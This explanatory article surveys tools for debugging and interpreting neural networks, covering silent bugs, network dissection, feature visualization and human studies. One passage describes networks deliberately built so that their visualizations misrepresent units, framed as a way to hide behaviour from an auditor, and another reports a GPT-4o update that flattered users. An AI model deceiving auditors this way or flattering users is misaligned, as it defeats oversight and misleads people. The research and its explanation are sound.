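# Inspecting the units of a neural network: visual and aggregate tools, and what they can explain

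## Why finding a fault in a neural network differs from debugging code

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word, by passing numbers through many stages of simple arithmetic. Programmers write the arithmetic, but they do not choose most of the numbers that govern it. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers over many examples until the outputs score well on some measure. The finished network therefore contains no written account of how it reaches an answer. Because debugging, the usual way of finding faults in software, only partly works on a trained network, researchers have built tools that record what happens inside the network and present it as pictures, statistics, maps and searchable catalogues. They use these tools to find out what the network's parts respond to and,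 in some cases, why it went wrong.

### Two faults

An online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free. A programmer writes a function that adds up the prices in the basket, stores the sum as `subtotal`, and grants free shipping if `subtotal > 50`. A test with a basket worth exactly 50 euros fails because the function charges for shipping. The programmer sets a breakpoint, which halts the program at a chosen line, then reruns the test and looks at the values in memory. `subtotal` correctly holds 50, but the next line checks whether 50 is greater than 50 and yields "false". Within a few minutes, the programmer has traced the fault to that one line, and changing `>` to `>=` makes all the tests pass.

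Suppose a phone app uses a neural network to name the object in a photograph. The network receives a colour image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. The app loads the photograph with OpenCV, an image library that orders the channels blue, green, red, while other Python imaging libraries put red first (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). If the network was trained on images with red first, it now receives every photograph with red and blue swapped, so a ripe tomato appears blue. The app doesn't crash, because the array has the right shape and its values are within the permitted range. The network still returns a label, often the correct one, because the swap preserves shapes and textures. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) tested this error on several standard classifiers and found that accuracy fell by 7 to 19%, depending on how much each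 model relied on absolute pixel values.

A developer who sees only a mediocre app could suspect the camera, the lighting or the training data. Qiu and colleagues report that such problems take engineers weeks or months. Their tool logs the values at each step of the app and sends the same images through a reference pipeline known to be correct. With the colour fault, the two logs already differ at the network's input, so the error must lie in the code that prepares the image. A short check then swaps the channels and compares the logs again. If they now agree, the channels were in the wrong order, and one line of code can reverse them.

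That line was missing from code that looks sensible. MobileNet, a network for phones, takes images with the red channel first, while the older VGG takes them with blue first, so the same loading code cannot be right for both. The correct order depends on how somebody prepared the training images, which the app's code may not record.

### The numbers inside a network

A layer is one stage of the network's computation, which takes in an array of numbers and produces another. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine how strongly each incoming value counts towards each outgoing one. In networks for images, most layers apply small sets of weights, using each set at every position in the picture. Each set acts as a detector for some pattern. A channel is a detector together with the grid of outputs it produces. The input has red, green and blue channels, while deeper layers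 have hundreds of channels that nobody has named.

A unit is an element of the network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for a given input. The word "unit" covers both a neuron, meaning one channel at one position, and a channel applied across the whole image. *Feature Visualization*, an article on synthesising images that excite chosen units, distinguishes the two by index, writing [x, y, z] for the neuron at position x, y in channel z and [:, :, z] for the entire channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents a layer as a cube of activations, with two dimensions for position and one for channel. A slice of the cube holds the activations of one channel, and a column holds the activations of all channels at one position, which form an activation vector.

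InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, gives an idea of the scale. It is an image classifier from 2014, small by present standards, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses it as its main example. The table of layers in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the paper that introduced the network, lists a module called 4a whose output has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels. One image therefore produces

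14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352

activations in this layer alone, or 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each. Reading them aloud at one per second would take nearly 28 hours. The module has about 364,000 weights, and the two modules that follow it have outputs of the same size. A breakpoint after 4a would work perfectly well. It would show the developer 100,352 numbers, none of them negative and none with a label. A million images, which is a common size for a training set, would yield about 100 billion.

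Many units are hard to name because they don't respond to a single recognisable thing. A polysemantic unit, for example, responds to several seemingly unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers disagree about how far, if at all, single neurons can be interpreted directly.

### Where the comparison with code breaks down

The programmer could find the shipping fault with a breakpoint because they already knew that `subtotal` should be 50. Nobody knows in advance what the activation of channel 11 at row 3, column 9 should be. Nobody specified it, and a second training run from a different random start would probably give channel 11 a different role. The ordinary software that networks run on has a similar problem. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) argues that no universal test can tell correct results from incorrect ones in these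 libraries, because what counts as correct depends on the function, the input and the context of the call.

Behaviour is also spread over many weights. A detector in module 4a applies the same weights at all 196 positions, whether the picture shows a dog or a lorry, and no single weight contains the rule that separates a dog from a wolf. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview by a software engineering laboratory, notes that a trained network has no equivalent of the line of code where a conventional program fails. Symptoms are also vague. If accuracy stalls, the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights) may be badly chosen, a layer may have stopped passing a signal, the data may be wrongly scaled, or the loss function (the score that training tries to lower) may not suit the task.

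A fault in a neural network often has no obvious symptom. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) defines a silent bug as one that causes wrong behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. The study examined 1,168 closed issues about Keras, a programming interface for building networks, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs that affected users' programs. Software that runs finished language models also has silent bugs. Of the 70 issues that *Ekka* (2026) analyses, the most common kind, at 43.8%, lowered scores on standard benchmarks while the text still looked fine.

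*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an error that affected BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that the company Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors over three and a half months. Several processors held identical copies of certain small layers. A logic error in the optimizer, the code that updates the weights, limited the size of the updates to these layers on the first processor only, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal throughout. The developers noticed the problem after 10 days, while investigating another error, and needed nine more to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the error in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.74% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.67% after 4,000.

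In other cases the cause lies in what the network learned from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more, with no failing test to reveal the problem. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The investigators later found that two thirds of the mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. A reward signal, meaning a score that training tries to raise, was supposed to encourage that playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. Because the fault was an incentive, a debugger would have had nothing to stop at. By OpenAI's account, the team made the diagnosis by comparing texts and counting words, and did not depend on looking at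 activations.

The goblins also show why repair is harder. Training had applied the reward only under the Nerdy personality, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit. A programmer can change a comparison in the shipping function without affecting the rest of the shop, but more training changes weights that other behaviour depends on, and testing changes separately may not reveal their combined effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model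 flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. Most of the tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after launch.

### Silent errors and the Umlaut tool

A faulty training program usually runs to the end and produces a poor model. The developer then has to infer the cause from the symptom, choose a remedy, and implement it in code. In *Exploratory and Explanatory Tools for ML Application Development*, Schoop (2022) observes that experts do this with rules of thumb learned over years, while novices tend to treat the network as a black box and sometimes give up. Schoop presents Umlaut as a tool for non-experts who build networks, based on the idea that a program might do part of what experienced developers do when they recognise common mistakes from their symptoms.

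Umlaut turns ten such rules into automatic checks. Four concern the data, such as whether input values fall outside the usual range of −1 to 1. Three concern the network's structure, and three concern its settings, such as whether the learning rate is outside the common range. Once the developer adds three lines to a Keras program, Umlaut checks the model before training and after every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data. When a check fails, a web page shows a warning beside the training curves, with an explanation, a suggested fix and sometimes a link to the line of code that may be at fault.

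To test Umlaut, Schoop planted three silent bugs in each of two short programs that classify small images. One bug set the learning rate to −1,000 instead of 0.001, so the network learned nothing. Another let the images for checking progress overlap with the training images, which barely affected accuracy. Fifteen people, fourteen of them graduate students, had 15 minutes for each program and used Umlaut on one of the two. On average, they found 2.8 of the three bugs and fixed 2.5 with Umlaut, compared with 1.8 found and 1.5 fixed without it. Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.004).

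The result is clear but narrow. Each of the six planted bugs corresponds to one of Umlaut's ten checks, so the study measures how much the tool helps with the kinds of fault its designer foresaw. One participant also admitted to scrutinising the program less where Umlaut had raised no warning. Results from a more recent tool, *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), show how much planted bugs can overstate a checker's usefulness. It runs 18 checks on a model before training starts, and on 191 models of unfamiliar design it detected 78% of the bugs that Gwardys had injected. But any tester of this kind could catch at most 3 of 28 real bugs that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, and 3 of 18 silent errors from the collection of Jiang and colleagues. Umlaut also monitors the training itself and may catch more, but its success rate on planted bugs is unlikely to hold for real ones.

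Umlaut uses the model's structure, its inputs and outputs, and measures such as loss and accuracy. It does not show the activations of inner layers, which later visual tools such as iNNspector display.

### What people who maintain networks report

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked practitioners how they test, debug and repair networks and where their tools fall short. They advertised a sign-up survey on LinkedIn and through their university and professional contacts, and received 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check. They then sent small random groups of these respondents a form with open questions about their debugging experience and selected those who gave detailed answers for interviews. By publication, they had completed four interviews of 30 to 45 minutes each, all with academic researchers, one of whom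 had also debugged networks in industry. The interviewers asked about personal experience and did not watch anyone work.

The interviewees named data as one of the most common sources of trouble. Inputs had the wrong shape or no sensible pattern, and people checked array dimensions by hand, stage by stage through the pipeline. They also described weights that grew beyond numerical limits, and a model that recognised names from one ethnic group poorly until its developer collected more such names and retrained it. They used commercial dashboards for tracking training runs, such as Comet ML and Weights & Biases, as well as print statements and home-made scripts. One interviewee preferred to have ChatGPT write the debugging code.

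According to Zohra and Johnson, existing tools help people build and train models and notice when something is wrong, but often do not explain why. The interviewees wanted specific suggestions, such as lowering the learning rate when the test loss keeps rising. They also wanted better teaching. One complained that tutorials show how to build a model, but "none explain what might go wrong and how ...". But they distrusted tools that promise to do everything, because they thought each extra function brings assumptions that a new dataset will eventually break.

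The study describes the experiences of four academics, chosen for the quality of their answers, so it cannot show how common those experiences are. Zohra and Johnson call the findings preliminary. For one respondent to the screening form, a very simple summary of activations was enough to find a fault. The respondent looked at the minimum and maximum of each layer, saw that values in the middle layers were exploding, and fixed the problem by normalising them.

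### What carries over from ordinary debugging

The code around a network is ordinary code, and it is a sensible place to look first. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three bugs in the software that serves the model. A routing error sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the requests to one model. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers corrected the routing, rolled back the other changes and replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one, all without having to interpret any units. The work was still difficult, because the company's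 evaluations had missed the decline and the compiler bug came and went depending on such things as whether debugging tools were switched on. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another round of complaints to three changes in its products.

Of the 88 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues collected, about a third came from users' own code and another third from the frameworks. Mathematical routines, hardware and compilers caused most of the rest. The collection is bound to favour faults in software over faults in what a network has learned, because it contains only errors that somebody had already diagnosed, mostly from the issue trackers of software libraries.

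Developers can do much of what a debugger allows inside a neural network. They can read any activation for any input, and they can rerun the same image and get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. They can also overwrite an activation and let the computation continue. PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, provides hooks for this, which are small functions that run whenever a chosen layer does. Gwardys used hooks to create faulty models, for instance by setting a middle layer's activations to zero or mixing them between the images in a batch.

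Replay is particularly useful when a correct version exists. Qiu and colleagues examined a compressed MobileNet that gave useless answers on a phone. They compared its activations with the original's, layer by layer, and saw the error jump at the second layer, which led them to a bug in the code for one type of operation. *TTrace* (2025) applies the same principle to training that runs across many processors, with a trusted run as the reference. It caught all 11 known silent bugs it was tested on, and 3 new ones.

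Both methods depend on having that correct version. When the fault is in the learned weights, there is usually no correct version to compare them with, so the developer has to work out what the units respond to and whether those responses affect the output.

### Observing, estimating and intervening

Suppose InceptionV1 labels a photograph "Labrador", and somebody wants to know whether a particular channel in module 4a contributed to that label. Three kinds of evidence can help answer this, and some support stronger conclusions than others.

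The simplest method is to observe the channel, recording its activations for this photograph and many others and looking for a pattern. If the activation is high whenever a picture contains floppy ears, the channel very probably responds to floppy ears or to something that accompanies them. This does not show whether later layers use that response. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post announcing the article of that name, acknowledges that the group's earlier pictures showed what neurons detect but not how the neurons connect to what the network does.

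Attribution tries to fill this gap with an estimate. Before it settles on a label, the network computes a score for each class, called a logit. Attribution estimates how much an activation contributed to a logit, usually from the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation changes by a tiny amount. For an activation *a* and a logit *y*, a common estimate is

attribution ≈ *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*.

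Multiplying an activation of 3 by a gradient of 0.2 gives an estimated contribution of 0.6. *Activation atlas* computes an attribution for each activation vector and every class, and describes the result as an approximation that generally depends on the surrounding context. The result is approximate partly because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the logit *y* equals *a* − 2 when the activation *a* is above 2, and zero otherwise. At *a* = 3, the logit and the gradient are both 1, so the estimated contribution is 3. Setting *a* to zero lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the estimate is three times the actual change.

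To learn what removing a unit does, one has to remove it. An intervention deliberately changes an activation and then runs the rest of the network. An ablation is an intervention that removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. If the score for "Labrador" drops when the channel is ablated, the channel affected this output, at least compared with the value that replaced it. Ablation does not show what the channel was responding to, which requires observing it over many images.

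## Showing what a single unit responds to

To find out what a channel responds to, researchers can look at the images that activate it most, compare its activations with image regions that people have labelled, or synthesise images that activate it as strongly as possible. Each method yields a word or a picture that people then treat as a description of the unit. Since 2020, experiments have tested how well the pictures describe units.

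### Sorting images by activation

Collecting top-activating examples requires only a trained network and a set of images. A program runs each image through the network up to the chosen layer and records one number for the channel, such as its average activation over all positions. It then shows the few images with the highest values, often nine.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that anyone looking at the images that most activate a unit still has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common. They added that often only part of an image raises the activation, and it is hard to tell by looking which part. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus addressed this problem in 2013 with a method that highlights the parts of an image responsible for a unit's activation.

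The top examples may also be unrepresentative. A reader can learn little from nine images out of a million about the thousands that activate the channel moderately, and top examples can mislead in language models as well. Showing examples from the middle and bottom of the range helps, and they are easy to find because the dataset is already sorted. *Feature Visualization* describes access to this full range as a big advantage of real images over synthesised ones.

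### Scoring a unit against labelled regions

A person who labels a unit "dog ears" after looking at nine photographs is making a judgement that others may not share. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced that judgement with a calculation. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark exact pixels, so the dataset records which part of a photograph is lamp and which is wall.

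To score channel *k*, the program first runs all the Broden images through the network and collects the channel's activations at every position. It sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed. A grid of activations is much coarser than the photograph, so the program enlarges it to the photograph's size by interpolation. It keeps the regions that reach the threshold, and these form the channel's mask, *M*. For each concept *c*, it then compares the mask with the region *L* that carries the label, using a measure called intersection over union:

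IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|

The numerator counts the pixels in both regions, and the denominator counts those in at least one. Both counts cover all images that have some label of the same category as *c*. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, they use the one with the highest score.

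That threshold is lenient. Suppose a channel's mask covers 100,000 pixels across the dataset, lamps cover 50,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both. The union is then 144,000 pixels and the score is 0.042, so the channel counts as a lamp detector even though 94% of its mask lies on other things. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. Because the mask's size is fixed at about 0.5% of the area, a colour that filled more than an eighth of all pixels could hardly reach a score of 0.04, even if the entire mask lay inside it.

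Human raters checked the labels for units in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. For each unit, they looked at 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already accepted a human description (194 of 256 in the last layer and 57 of 96 in the first).

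The program does worse in early layers largely because Broden has too few labels for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something recognisable but absent from Broden gets a low score, so a low score doesn't prove that a unit is uninterpretable. A label can also be too specific for the evidence. For example, the program labelled one unit a "crosswalk" detector, while a person had described it as "horizontal lines".

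Bau and colleagues also tested whether random mixtures of units could be labeled as well as single units. They replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels, using a rotation that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network could still classify images just as well. The number of distinct concepts with a detector nevertheless fell by 80%, which is strong evidence that single channels line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do.

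### Synthesising an image

Sorting and scoring can only turn up what the image collection contains. Erhan and colleagues proposed dropping that restriction and treating the search for a strongly activating input as an optimisation problem, which they called activation maximization. The resulting pictures are now usually called feature visualizations. In its general form, the task is to find the image

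*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)],

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for image *x*, *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. Erhan and colleagues did not use a penalty term. They held the overall magnitude of the pixel values fixed, since otherwise a program could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

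The search usually starts from an image of random noise. The program runs it through the network, reads the activation, and computes the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel. It then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the objective fastest:

*x* ← *x* + *η* ∂(*a* − *λR*)/∂*x*,

where *η* is the step size. The program repeats this until the activation stops rising or a set number of steps is complete. The calculation is nearly the same as in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

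For a unit in the first layer, one can find the best image by hand. The unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, *a* = *w* · *x*. If the penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, the gradient is *w* − 2*λx*, which is zero at *x* = *w*/(2*λ*), so the best image is the unit's weights displayed as a picture. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may stop at different local maxima depending on where it starts. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern. However, their networks were small and were trained on handwritten digits and 12-pixel-wide patches of photographs.

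Without any penalty, the optimization loop on a large network produces an image close to static, full of fine patterns that mean nothing to a person but activate the unit strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. According to the article, the patterns come partly from layers that skip or merge positions and so leave a checkerboard in the gradient, but nobody fully understands the effect.

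One way to suppress the static is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also blurs genuine edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect when the image moves by a few pixels, so successive steps stop reinforcing it, while a shape such as an ear remains recognisable. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The method also adjusts the image as a sum of waves instead of pixel by pixel, which further reduces the static.

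The most lifelike pictures come from searching only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate, but it is then unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator. Researchers have looked for a better compromise between realism and faithfulness to the unit for more than a decade. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new penalties because earlier pictures were hard to recognise. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed penalties may bring in biases from outside the network, and finds that recent methods based on image generators work poorly for units inside a network.

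A single picture may show only one of the things that activate a unit. For unit 143 in module 4a of InceptionV1, the basic loop gives an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggests the top of a dog's head. The 2017 article added a term to the objective to reward differences among several images. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the common element seemed to be fur texture. Photographs from the dataset, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur, broadly confirmed this. For unit 55 in module 4e, the same technique produced images of cats, foxes and cars, so this unit is polysemantic. The loop can also make pictures from averages of many activation vectors, as it does for activation atlases.

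### Causes and companions

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesis is useful even when a large set of photographs is available, because it separates what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. In photographs, dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so nine pictures of dogs are consistent with a unit for eyes, faces or fur. Synthesis starts from noise and adds only what raises the objective. If the resulting image shows eyes without faces, the faces in the photographs were probably incidental.

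One weakness of this argument is that the objective includes more than the activation. Penalties and transformations also shape the image, and the article acknowledges that the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes. The argument can still be tested. If it is right, people who have seen synthesised images of a unit should predict its responses better than people who have seen photographs, particularly when asked which part of an image matters.

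### What people can predict from the pictures

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The task was about as easy as it could be, because one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

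In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82 ± 4% with synthesised reference images and 92 ± 2% with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Participants also gave correct answers nearly four seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 72 ± 4% with synthesised images and 91 ± 3% with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference. Using channels picked for their interpretability didn't help much either, which is evidence against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good.

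Photographs may have an unfair advantage over synthetic images because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that people want to understand how networks handle natural images. That seems fair for judging practical usefulness. But the task only requires people to recognise a resemblance, and somebody who matches dogs with dogs will succeed whether the channel responds to faces or to fur. The results are therefore little evidence for or against the claim that synthesis isolates causes.

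Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that claim. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel more. The participants were 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of five conditions, and two of the researchers, who served as experts.

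Participants chose correctly 60 ± 3% of the time without reference images and 67 ± 4% of the time with synthesised ones. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the decisive patch all gave between 66% and 67%. The two experts did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy whose main object remains visible, a rule that ignores the channel, scores about 63%.

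This experiment is the most direct evidence on the defence of synthesis, and its result counts against that defence. If synthesised images showed people what drives a unit while photographs left them guessing, the two conditions should have differed, but they did not. However, a square of that size often hides an eye together with much of the face around it, so the experiment could have missed an advantage of synthesised images in telling such fine details apart. It also tested only one network and one method of synthesis.

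*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) later repeated the covering task with 174 participants and several recipes for synthesising images, and found that success depended on both the recipe and the network. Its units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a known class, so the result may not apply to hidden units. *VITAL* (2025) describes a newer recipe that brings the statistics of synthesised images closer to those of real ones. In a study with 58 people, it did better than other recipes, including when participants matched pictures of inner units to photographs or described a picture in their own words. Synthesis can evidently be improved, but comparing recipes with one another doesn't show that any of them works better than a sorted list of photographs.

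Larger networks have not made the task easier. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the choice between two photographs to compare nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a model with 89 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model, and the newest designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs were more helpful than synthesised images in every comparison, including for a model trained to resist adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had expected such training to yield better synthesised images. It did, but photographs remained far more helpful. Accuracy dropped sharply when the two test images came from less extreme parts of the unit's activation range.

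Even the 80% overstates what people had understood. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two of these models, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, presumably because the weakly activating images let them rule out one of the options. ResNet-50 had looked slightly more interpretable in the 2023 study, at 83% against 80%, but the order reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline. The advantage of photographs over synthesized images probably survives this correction, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they showed no weakly activating images.

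Colin and colleagues then tried tasks that participants couldn't answer by ruling out options. Participants studied a synthesised image and nine photographs, with heatmaps marking where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new image or described it in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of learned features, so they aren't single channels. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The median score ranged from 71 to 86, where clicking at random would score about 50.

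A network trained in the older way, on labelled images, scored highest. DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, scored lowest, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than in those of any other model. People may therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a picture that seems easy to read. All participants saw photographs and synthesised images together, so it is unclear from the study which of the two helped.

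### Networks built to give false pictures

People may do poorly with a picture because it is hard to read or because it misrepresents the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues examined the second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant images. They built two kinds of network in which this happens.

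The first uses a circuit of six units inside InceptionV1. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. A further unit, *E*, is the output of a small classifier trained to give 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of the synthesis loop. That classifier has an easy job, because the loop starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. The remaining three units combine these signals:

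*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

*A* = *B* + *C*

The constant *k* is at least as large as any activation of *D* or *F*. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero, *C* equals *F*, and *A* responds to feathers. During synthesis, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero, *B* equals *D*, and the loop produces an image of a doughnut. Anyone who relied on this image would label *A* a doughnut unit, although *A* does not respond to doughnuts in any photograph.

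Geirhos and colleagues copied the circuit for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle the units' pictures at will or replace them with an image such as the Mona Lisa. On ImageNet, the network's first choice was correct for 68.744% of photographs, down from 69.146%. The small loss came from errors by the circuit's classifier, which classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly.

The second method needs no classifier. It relies on synthesis usually pushing activations well beyond those any photograph produces. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, with a threshold so high that the term stays at zero for photographs. During synthesis, the activation rises past the threshold, and the added term dominates, so its gradient steers the image towards a pattern the researchers chose. The synthesized images for all 512 units were nearly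 identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Both constructions require someone with access to the network and a motive to deceive, such as a company that wants to hide a behaviour from an auditor. An auditor who also looked at top-activating photographs would have caught the first trick, because those photographs are the same for *A* and *F*. But this check can also be fooled. Geirhos and colleagues cite separate work that manipulates the top photographs without changing the synthesised pictures.

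### Different paths in an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified InceptionV1 network. They reasoned that a good synthesised image of the class "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. They chose ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and compared activations layer by layer using a rank correlation, which measures whether two inputs put a layer's activations in a similar order. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

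The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a synthesised cat was about as dissimilar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. Unfamiliar input alone doesn't explain this, because photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes, were much more similar to one another within each class than the synthesised images were to photographs of their own class.

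Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, and they recommend using them to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them. The recommendation is sound, but the conclusion is broader than the experiment, which covers one network, one visualization recipe and only units in the output layer. The correlation also includes every position in a layer as well as every channel, so an image that repeats a cat's face across the frame may score low partly because of its layout. The result does establish that a picture can activate the right output unit through a different path in the network than photographs do, and that a viewer can't tell this from the picture.

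### What a maximum leaves open

Better recipes might close that gap, but Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no recipe of this kind can be guaranteed to work in general. They treat a unit as a function *f* that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. The user receives perfect visualizations, namely the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with both values. They then ask how well the user can predict *f* for a new image.

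Always guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest values gives an error of at most half the range. By the theorem, no method of prediction can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any way of reading the pictures, there is another possible unit with the same pictures for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds for functions in general, neural networks, networks that minimise an average error on some data, piecewise linear functions, and monotonic functions.

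A one-dimensional example shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose an image is a single brightness value from 0 to 1. One unit's activation stays at 0 up to brightness 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at brightness 1. Another unit's activation rises from 0 to 1 by brightness 0.5 and stays there. For both units, a visualization could correctly show that brightness 0 gives the minimum activation and brightness 1 gives the maximum. But at brightness 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them.

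A second theorem shows that the user cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Assumptions about *f* help only when they are very strong. If *f* is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, the guaranteed error can still be as large as a quarter of the range. If the user knows that activations change only slowly as the image changes, they can sometimes tell which extreme is closer. They can be certain of predicting an activation exactly only if *f* is constant or is a straight-line function of a single input. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result extends to top-activating photographs, because two functions can share their ten highest points and still differ greatly near them.

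The theorem is consistent with the experiments in which people predicted activations well above chance, because it concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading unit with the same pictures could exist, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces one. Their proof suggests that simpler units should be easier to predict, and they tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which human scores already existed. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of synthesis tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.36. A second measure of simplicity, based on how far the whole synthesis path departed from a straight line, showed no relation to the scores.

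## Summarising many units with counts, averages and groups

The methods so far describe one unit at a time. Module 4a of InceptionV1 has 512 channels, and someone who wants to know how the network handles cats will not study a set of pictures for each one. Summaries over many units and inputs make the task manageable by discarding numbers, but what a tool discards limits what its users can find.

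### A table of activations

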